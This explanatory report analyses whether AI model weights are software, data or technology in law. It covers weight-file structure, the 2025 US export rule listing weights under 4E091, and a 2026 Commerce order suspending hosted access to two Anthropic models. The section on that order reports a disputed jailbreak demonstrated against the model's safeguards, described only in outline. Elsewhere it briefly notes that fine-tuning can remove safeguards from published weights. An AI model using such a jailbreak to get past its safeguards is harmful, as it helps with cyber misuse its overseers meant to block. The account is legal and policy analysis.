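# Are trained AI model weights software, data or something new in law?

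## What a weight file is and why its legal label matters

The weights, or parameters, of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. When a company finishes training a chatbot or an image generator, most of what it has paid for is a file of these numbers, and anyone who copies the file has most of what they need to run the model.

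Legislators wrote much of the law that now applies to weights before such files were commercially important. Officials, judges and scholars have had to fit them into older categories, and they have chosen different ones: technology, a copy of other works, a trade secret, personal data, a product, a component. Much of the argument is about whether weights are software or data. Engineers use both words, so their usage doesn't settle the question. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, defines a model as "a computer program" and its parameters as "numerical components" that come out of training.

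### What a model download contains

Developers make a model by training a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training a large model uses billions or trillions of examples.

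A downloaded model is a folder of files. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files* lists the contents of one such folder, for a language model with about 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Four files hold the weights and total about 14.2 gigabytes (GB). A 680-byte configuration file records the settings of the architecture, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The architecture is the fixed pattern of calculations that uses the weights. A few more files, megabytes in size, belong to the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The folder also contains a licence and a readme. The weights take up about twenty million times as much space as the configuration file.

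The size of a weight file is the number of weights times the bytes each one occupies. Seven billion weights at 2 bytes each make 14 GB. Ai2's *OLMo-7B*, another model of the same class, has a weight file of 27.6 GB, which is consistent with 4 bytes per weight. Developers can also store the weights less precisely to make the file smaller. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI stored 116.8 billion parameters in 60.8 gibibytes (about 65 GB) by keeping most of them at roughly 4.25 bits, about half a byte. Rounding of this kind can change almost every number in a file while leaving the model's behaviour nearly the same, which is a problem for any rule that identifies a model by the exact contents of its file.

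The folder often lacks the inference code, the program that loads the weights and carries out the calculations. That code usually comes from somewhere else. vLLM, a widely used example, reads the configuration, tokenizer and weights from the folder and runs the model with its own code. *Loading models*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of these downloads, explains that code first builds the layers from the configuration and fills them with random numbers. At that point the model runs, but its output is meaningless. The code then replaces the random numbers with the trained weights.

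Lawyers have drawn the same distinction. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases* (2024) treats the file that runs the model as "a classic piece of software" that raises no particular difficulties, and says the difficult legal questions concern the larger file of weights.

Engineers use the word "model" for the architecture, for the weights and for the two together, as Hugging Face acknowledges. Legislators who later defined the word in statutes had to choose among these meanings. In this report, a model is the architecture plus the weights. An AI system is a model plus the interface, filters and other software through which people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

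### One stored number, two behaviours

To answer a question, a language model's inference code turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of the first layer, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function. The results go into the second layer, and so on to the last, which yields a score for every piece of text in the vocabulary. The code picks a piece with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The arithmetic is elementary. The values of the weights determine whether a model writes good French or nonsense.

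A single unit is enough to show this. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and one stored number, b. It outputs 1 when x1 + x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

| x1 | x2 | Sum with b = −1.5 | Output | Sum with b = −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With b at −1.5, the unit computes AND, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With b at −0.5, it computes OR, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. If the unit controls a vault with two keys, the first value requires both keyholders to be present, while the second lets either of them open the vault alone. An inspector who compared the code of the two installations would find no difference, because only the value of b differs.

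The number b is plainly data, since the code reads it much as a thermostat reads the temperature someone has set. But b can also be seen as an instruction, because it is the only difference between a safe vault and an unsafe one, and a programmer would normally write that difference as an instruction. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) treats a single-layer network as a program with one instruction, and the inner layers of a deep network as the program's instructions.

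The unit also illustrates fine-tuning. If the OR unit is trained further on examples of AND, it gets the single-key case wrong at first, so the training algorithm lowers b until the errors stop. The code and the file size stay the same, but the unit now computes AND. Developers fine-tune full-sized models to make them better at medicine, say, or more polite, and this usually takes far less computation than the original training. The effect of a change is hard to guess from its size. Any b above −2 and up to −1 gives AND, and any b above −1 and up to 0 gives OR, so moving b from −1.9 to −1.1 has no effect on the unit's output, whereas moving it from −1.0 to −0.9 disables the two-key rule.

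### Data to the interpreter, program to the user

Volunteers who assemble free operating systems faced the classification problem early because they apply different licensing rules to code and to other material. On the legal mailing list of Fedora, one such system, a contributor who signs as Richard (2024) argued that weights belong with "content", the class that covers images and audio files, because they "don't function by themselves". Richard did see a resemblance to object code, the machine-readable output of a compiler, though, since weights too are the result of running a process on something else.

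Russ Allbery (2025) took a stricter view on a mailing list at Debian, a similar project. He wrote that AI models are software and that free software must come with its source code. He did not accept that weights are source code, because nobody can analyse them to learn how the developer built the model or labelled the data. Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that a neural network's source code is its training data. A proposal to add a rule of this kind to Debian's policy, recorded in its *General Resolution* (2025), would have kept models without their training data or training program out of the main archive, but its proposer withdrew it.

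Nobody in these exchanges had the technical facts wrong. A computer holds instructions and data in the same memory, as numbers, and whether a given stretch of numbers is instructions or data depends on what reads it. A Python script is text to the editor that opens it, input to the interpreter that carries it out, and a program to the person who runs it to sort invoices. Weights relate to inference code as a script relates to its interpreter. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) deliberately uses this relationship in a design where a compiler turns a description of a task into a block of learned parameters, which a fixed neural network then runs.

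Packaging can also move a weight file from data to software. *Introducing llamafile* (Hood and Tunney, 2023) presented a tool that turns a 4 GB file of weights into an executable that runs on six operating systems, with nothing to install. The executable contains the same weights as the original data file.

*Machine structure oriented control code logic* (2007) draws a finer distinction between control code, which is whatever steers a machine, and programs, which are control code produced by programming. A neural network acquires its control code in another way, so by this test its weights steer the machine without being a program. The paper also gives an example that challenges the view that steering a machine is enough to make something software. A robot finds its way to a target using geographical data that its owner has loaded. This map steers the robot, so it is control code, but few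 people would call it a program.

A partial reply to this is that a map describes a place and can be checked against it, whereas the −1.5 in the vault unit describes nothing and only selects a function. Most of the weights in a language model seem closer to the −1.5, although some also preserve recognisable passages of training text, which do look like stored information. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) draws no sharp boundary between programs and weights. It treats both as parameters that specify a solution within some framework, and the parameters count as a program when they are few and specific enough.

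A judge can therefore find several workable definitions in computer science, but no reason to prefer one for legal purposes. It is more useful to ask which features of ordinary software or data a particular rule relies on, and whether weights have them.

### Beside a spreadsheet, a photograph and compiled code

| | Who wrote it? | Can a person read it? | Does it act? | Can someone change a part predictably? |
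|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | A person enters figures and formulas | Yes, cell by cell | Its formulas recalculate inside a spreadsheet program | Yes; the formulas show what will follow |
| Photograph | A photographer, with a camera | Yes, at a glance | No; other software displays it | Yes; retouching one corner leaves the rest alone |
| Compiled code | Programmers write the source, a compiler translates it | With difficulty; specialists can reconstruct much of it | Yes, when a processor executes it | Yes, through the source code |
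| Weights | An algorithm finds the numbers, from data that people chose | Hardly, beyond very small networks | Only through inference code, whose output they then determine | Seldom by hand; fine-tuning shifts behaviour as a whole |

Until recently, nobody wrote a model's weights directly. People chose only the data, the architecture and the training method. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to write out a network's weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that in a single reply, without tools or any training of the network, Astra produced 20,486 weights that play a version of the arcade game Breakout. The network scored 517, while one with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of conventional training. This is still an exception, because a model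 with 7 billion weights is some 340,000 times larger. But it weakens the argument that weights cannot be a program because no one programs them, since a network Astra wrote to a specification is the same kind of file as a trained one.

The Open Weights definition, which the Open Source Initiative credits to the licensing expert Heather Meeker, rests on the premise that weights are "not human-readable nor debuggable". AI systems can now read some of them. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra named the game each of four small networks had learned to play, but failed in all four attempts to pick out, from the weights alone, a language model with a habit of flattering its users. Astra's reading seems to become less reliable even when networks are still small. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Yang in which Astra,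 without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but relied on datasets it already knew to interpret the weights. It mistook a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. These were mostly single runs with one model, but they suggest that a court-appointed expert is unlikely to be able to open a 14 GB file and report what is in it. Experts learn far more by running the model than by reading its weights.

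On the question of whether weights act, the contrast with compiled code is weaker than it looks. Compiled code does nothing without a processor, and a script does nothing without an interpreter. Weights need one more layer of software than compiled code does. (Some older file formats can also carry ordinary code that runs when a user loads them, a security problem that has nothing to do with what the weights compute.)

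The most surprising recent results concern whether weights can be changed predictably. Takehi and colleagues had Astra repair the controller of a car in a physics game. Astra edited 3.5% of the controller's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. According to Ahmed's summary of the same work, Astra also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the weights. Ahmed cautions that an edit can raise a score because the editor searched until something worked, without understanding the network. A programmer who fixes one line of a tax calculator can usually trace which other results will change. Nobody can trace the effects of an edit to weights in this way, so the only way to find side effects is to test for them.

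### Who holds the file

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed-weight if they stay with the developer or partners it has chosen. Most people use closed models through hosted access, in which they send a request over the internet and the provider's servers run the model and return only the output.

There are positions in between. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, point out that OpenAI has given a few research institutes tightly controlled access to its weights. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on terms that allow commercial use and modification.

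Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) in 2025, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported a British government institute's finding that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

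For a lawyer, the main difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights is control after release. A developer that hosts a model can change it overnight, log its use or switch it off. Once weights are public, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses, no one can recall them, and users can fine-tune away the safeguards (the trained behaviour and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests). A rule about transferring the file covers a download but not hosted access, even though a customer abroad may get the same answers either way.

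### What each label brings with it

A weight file can have more than one legal label. It can be a trade secret and also contain personal data, for example, because different officials apply different tests for different purposes.

In export control, the label determines which entry on a control list covers the file, and so whether sending it abroad requires a licence. The main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover civilian items that also have military uses and treat software and technology as separate categories, each with its own exceptions.

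The legal label affects who can claim rights over a weight file. If weights are a program, the developer may own the copyright, provided that a human author contributed enough. If they are a database, European law offers a different right, which rewards investment, but the Kluwer article quotes a recital of the governing directive that excludes programs used to make or operate a database from the meaning of "database". If the weights amount to a copy of the books or pictures in the training data, the owners of those works may have a claim against everyone who copies the file.

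If weights count as personal data, data protection law gives whoever holds them duties to the people the data is about. The holder needs a legal ground to keep the file, and those people can ask to see what it contains about them, or to have errors corrected and entries deleted. In a spreadsheet, the holder can do this by finding the person's row, but in a weight file they would have to find and change that person's traces among billions of numbers without damaging the rest.

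Liability depends on whether the thing is a product. If it is, a person injured by a defect can often recover from the maker without proving carelessness, while a claim over bad information or a bad service usually requires that proof. The owner of the two-key vault would therefore want b to count as part of a product.

Duties under security law apply mostly to software and its components. Makers have to look for vulnerabilities, tell customers about them and supply fixes. These duties rest on the assumption that someone can locate a flaw and repair it in every copy. A company that serves a closed model from its own machines can at least replace the file, but one that has published its weights can only offer a new version and hope people download it.

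## The 2025 US export rule that listed weights as technology

The EAR sort everything they cover into commodities, software and technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology, such as a chip or a server. Software is a collection of programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that someone can convert into a form it can execute. Technology is the information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item, whether it comes as a blueprint, a formula, a table or a conversation.

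Each entry on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of sensitive items, has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the subject (4 is computers), and the letter gives the group. A, B and C are for equipment and materials, D is for software and E is for technology. For example, 4A090 covers certain computers built with advanced AI chips, 4D090 covers software specially designed for developing or producing those computers, and 4E001 covers the know-how for making them.

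In January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added an entry for the weights of the most advanced AI models to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the EAR, issued the rule and numbered the entry 4E091. The letter E classified weights as technology, the same group as blueprints.

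### Why technology and not software

Commerce wanted to control weights partly because producing them takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, while a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. It also reasoned that whoever holds the weights can more easily remove the model's safeguards, and that a single theft could permanently end any control over the weights because anyone can copy the file with ordinary equipment.

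None of this explains why Commerce chose E over D. The preamble even describes AI models as "software programs", with weights as their parameters. The closest thing to a reason is the argument that an adversary who has everything except the weights still can't use the model, which would make weights information necessary for using an item. That fits the wording of the definition but is odd in practice, because nobody learns how to build anything by reading a weight file, as an engineer does from a blueprint. Commerce was worried about what the model could do once it was running.

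The EAR already controlled encryption software under entry 5D002. According to a note to that entry, the control exists because of the software's "functional capacity" and not its informational value, and officials treat the software like a commodity for licensing purposes. Commerce could have written a similar note for weights.

The main practical difference between group D (software) and group E (technology) concerns foreign nationals inside the United States. Under the EAR, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California has made a "deemed export", as if it had sent the information to that person's home country. The rule does not cover object code. If Commerce had listed weights as software, a developer could have argued that they are more like object code than source code, and that giving a foreign colleague access to them in the office was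 therefore not an export. Because it listed them as technology, Commerce had to write an exemption so that laboratories could keep working normally. The exemption covers permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

Classifying weights as software would have changed little else. The EAR exclude both published software and published technology, so open-weight models would have been exempt either way. Commerce wrote the licence exceptions specifically for 4E091 and could have done the same for a software entry. If it had classified weights as a commodity, however, the exclusion for published material would not have applied, because it covers only software and technology.

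### Counting operations

The entry covers the parameters of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Commerce used training compute as a stand-in for capability. It excluded smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

A technical note shows how to count the operations, using a simple network with N weights. Running one training example through the network takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D examples therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. By this formula, a model with 500 billion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 33 trillion examples. A model with 7 billion weights, like the one in the previous section, would need about 2,400 trillion. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data doesn't.

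Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's ability at a much lower cost. Commerce anticipated this, so if more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model, the developer has to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer has to add the operations spent training that other model as well.

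The control therefore depends on how the model was trained. Of two files with the same size and format, one can be controlled and the other not, and a customs officer could not tell which by opening them. The officer would have to rely on the exporter's training records.

### The exclusions and a worked example

A note to 4E091 excludes weights that have been "published", which under the EAR means available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that every open-weight model, including Llama and DeepSeek, qualifies automatically. That may not be true of models whose licences carry conditions, such as Meta's separate terms for very large companies, but Commerce plainly meant to exclude open-weight models.

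Another note excludes closed models trained with fewer operations than a set threshold. The threshold is an estimate of how many operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model. Commerce reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. An exporter could classify its own model using official guidance or ask the bureau to do it.

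This threshold rises as open-weight models improve. If open-weight models trailed closed ones by only months on the general benchmarks the rule relies on, as the British institute found for cyber capabilities, the rule would stop covering many closed models within a year of their release.

A model derived from a published one stays outside the control unless the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the benchmark just described, whichever is higher. The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry gives 2.5 × 10²⁵, as does *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

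Suppose the best published model took 20 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and this figure is also the benchmark. The limit for extra training is then a quarter of that, 5 × 10²⁵, because this is higher than the fixed figure. A company downloads the model, trains it for another 4 × 10²⁵ operations and keeps the result private. The total is now 24 × 10²⁵, above the general threshold of 10²⁶, but the company can send the weights abroad without a licence under 4E091 because the extra training was within the limit. If it adds 6 × 10²⁵ instead, the new weights are controlled.

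The rule would also control a closed model that a competitor trained from scratch with 24 × 10²⁵ operations, even if it were no better than the first company's. The test therefore favors building on published work. In January 2025 the fixed figure would have decided most cases, because 25% of the benchmark exceeds that figure only when the benchmark is above 10²⁶ operations, and Commerce knew of no open-weight model trained with more than that.

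### Weights made abroad, and where to keep them

Many developers outside the United States train their models on chips made with American technology. To cover these models, Commerce adapted a rule for factories. Under the EAR, a product made abroad can fall under American jurisdiction if it comes from a plant, or a major component of one, that is subject to the regulations. Commerce counted listed AI chips and servers as major components of a plant. A data centre in Brazil, for example, that trained a large enough closed model on such chips would therefore have produced an item subject to American export law.

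An owner doesn't always need a licence to export weights that fall under US jurisdiction. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, reproduces the provisions. Commerce required a licence to export 4E091 weights to any country, and told its officials to refuse by default if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and its 18 partners. A company headquartered inside that group could use a licence exception to receive weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

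A note to the rule on foreign-made weights covers versions that have been fine-tuned or quantised (stored with less precision). Without the note, a developer might have argued that rounding the numbers had created a new item. A rounded copy has the same training history as the original, so the note avoids the problem of identifying a model by the exact contents of its file. Commerce added in the preamble that the rule would still apply if the later training were done on uncontrolled chips.

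The licence exception set security conditions for wherever the weights were stored. The operator had to meet a demanding federal standard for cloud services, have an outside assessor check compliance every year, and vet staff who could enter the data centre unescorted. Server rooms could not have windows, and the weights had to be kept on machines that held no other organisation's data.

The most specific condition, aimed at leaks, required the operator to work out the rate at which each interface needed to send out information and to cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a 1-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. These rules protect a large quantity of data, and they would make as much sense for a file of medical records.

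Commerce imposed no new restrictions on customers abroad who used a model over the internet, and presented this as a way to share the benefits while keeping the weights secure. In a June 2026 order to one company, however, it treated access to hosted models as an export. Just Security has argued that export rules suit discrete transfers of static information and fit badly with systems that produce unlimited answers on demand. Weights are the part of an AI system that those rules fit best, because a weight file is static and moves in discrete transfers. But controlling the file does not control the model's answers, some of which may themselves contain controlled technical information.

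### An unenforced rule still on the books

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce wrote that it "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release, but only that it "initiated" one in the PDF. It later explained that it had started the rescission process and would publish a regulation to complete it.

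Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before the rules can take effect, and it allows Congress to vote to reject them. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*.

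GAO assessed the two parts of the announcement separately. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so there was nothing to review, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal a regulation. It concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. That decision applied to everyone the export rule covered and suspended their obligations in practice, and Commerce had told GAO that it would have a "significant positive impact" on the market.

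Commerce had argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. GAO accepts that argument when an agency changes its priorities without changing people's legal duties, but it found that a blanket refusal to apply a regulation goes further. GAO can't make Commerce enforce the rule, and its decision did not revive the licence requirement in practice.

4E091 was therefore still formally on the list in spring 2026. Commerce had confirmed to GAO that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the repeal was complete, and GAO found the licence requirement for weights still there in April. As of July, the Federal Register's record for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) still linked the rule to a planned measure called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". AGORA marks the rule as defunct, and companies can treat it that way, but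 as of July it had not been formally repealed.

### Does it make sense to exempt published weights?

Commerce defended the exclusion of open-weight models by arguing that small research groups can study their safety and small companies can use them to build products such as translation tools without negotiating with a large developer. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", partly because the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones.

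*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions. Under the rule, an American developer with a powerful closed model might fail to get a licence to send the weights to a single company in Brazil, yet it could post the same file on the internet for everyone. The security guidelines for data centres also state that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication" of weights. Commerce had warned that one diverted copy could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's full capabilities, and a published copy could do the same.

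Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it still controls the file, and a licensing officer could refuse permission to publish. The usual objection to a ban is that it can't work. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for restricting dangerous open-weight models, but quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". This is a good reason not to chase copies that are already public, but a weaker reason to exempt the act of publication.

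Peng's other point, that an American ban would mostly stop legitimate American companies and researchers, is harder to answer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. If Commerce had dropped the exclusion, the rule on foreign-made weights could have applied to some of them, since it covers models trained abroad on controlled chips. But Commerce could have done little to stop a Chinese company from posting weights in China.

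Commerce exempted published weights as a policy choice, not because the technology label required it. The EAR keep published encryption software under control unless its source code meets separate conditions, so there was a precedent for controlling a file that anyone can download. Controlling published weights would have raised the constitutional question of whether publishing them is protected speech. The case for the exemption depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

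Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that publication ends the developer's control, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The AI Diffusion Rule contained several controls that applied before publication. It required licences for the chips needed to train large models. It also included a warning to American cloud companies to look into the risk of illegal export before training a very large model for a customer whose parent company was outside the partner countries.

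Access to chips still matters after a model's weights are published, though less than before. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, as Hedlin notes, so a shortage of chips limits who can run them. Others are small enough to run on a personal device, so they can only be controlled before publication.

Governments have begun to consider restrictions on the developers themselves. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to them. Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. A Chinese restriction could stop Chinese companies from publishing their weights, which the American rule could not do, because the Chinese government has authority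 over those companies.

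## The 2026 order that treated access to a model as an export

The AI Diffusion Rule left customers abroad free to use American models over the internet. But on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers had only hosted access to both models, so Commerce was treating the use of a model as an export.

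### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic first shared Mythos in April, with a limited group of companies and institutions. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered the model's skill at finding security flaws too risky for wider distribution. In June it released Fable 5, a version for the general public. When customers asked Fable 5 certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, a different model answered.

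Thubron writes in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that the order cut off Fable three days after it became available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, it switched both models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing them.

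The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. In his account, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

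Anthropic said the letter contained no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly, though it expected someone eventually would.

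Both sides accept that someone got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much this unlocked. The public statements don't settle the disagreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department makes such assessments.

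On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions could now use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes. He left the restrictions on Fable, the weaker model, in place, so for a few days Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a licence to use it.

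Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable would return worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

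### The legal basis for the letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national was new.

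Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was 15 CFR 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines this use fairly narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining military goods that support an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of refusal.

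It is hard to see how this covers a programmer in Canada. Commerce could point out that the regulation also mentions diversion, since a foreign intelligence service can open an account through a front company in any country. That would help explain a worldwide rule, but not one based on nationality, because an American could open the account just as easily. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported cyber capabilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person regardless of country.

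The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies, such as "informing a person that a license is required" in the text on GovInfo. However, this power applies only to technology the government has already identified under an earlier subsection. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* assigns that identification to an interagency process that must include a public comment period.

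Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this step in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler answered in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. That answer is reasonable for 744.22, which contains no such step, but weaker for section 4817, where identifying the technology comes first.

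Commerce never had to decide whether a model is software or technology, because section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, including items not on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary classification numbers. This would give all developers the same technical thresholds. BIS would also have to classify the model, since software in that series goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521.

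The missing label matters because the EAR define "export" differently for different things. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending any item out of the United States is an export. Sharing something with a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export" only if it "releases" technology or source code. A release happens when the person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange.

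### The weights, the running model and its answers

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, any use of the running model, and the dangerous content it can produce. When the weights stay on the provider's servers, controls on each of these affect different people.

| Object of control | Foreign engineer in California who can open the weight file | Programmer in Canada who sends prompts |
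|---|---|---|
| Weights | Covered, if weights are technology | Not covered, because the file never leaves the server |
| Running model | Covered, if using it counts as a release | Covered, if using it counts as sending the model abroad |
| Individual answers | Covered only when an answer contains controlled technology | The same, although exports to Canada often need no licence |

Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit, since they are "the actual technology item itself". But a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers. It would mainly have restricted Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

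Under existing rules, a company can keep unclassified technology or software on a foreign server without this counting as an export if the file has end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and the server is not in a country under an arms embargo. Giving a foreign person the key can then count as the release. This rule would suit a backup copy of a weight file, but it would not help a company run the model abroad, because the server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

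#### Does using a model release it?

Commerce's order covered much more than the weights, and in doing so it departed from the department's own past advice. In an opinion on companies that rent out computing capacity, BIS (2009) found that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. A 2011 opinion, summarised in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), extended this to a cloud company's foreign technicians. The company did not need deemed export licences for them merely because customers had stored controlled data on its machines.

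The 2014 opinion comes closest to Fable's case. A company had asked about programs that customers could use in full over the internet but not download. BIS answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets processed data back has not received an export of software. A prompt and its answer follow the same pattern. BIS added that "there may be export of technology" in such a case, but did not explain when.

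These opinions answered particular companies about their own facts, and none of those companies was offering a model that could find security flaws by itself. The customers in the 2009 opinion also chose the programs they ran on rented machines, whereas Anthropic supplied the model as well. But businesses had relied on the opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. If Commerce had changed its position on remote access, it could have announced the change publicly.

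Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a related argument about the word "release". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that technology has to be revealed to count as released, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Someone who chats with Fable sees none of its weights, architecture or source code.

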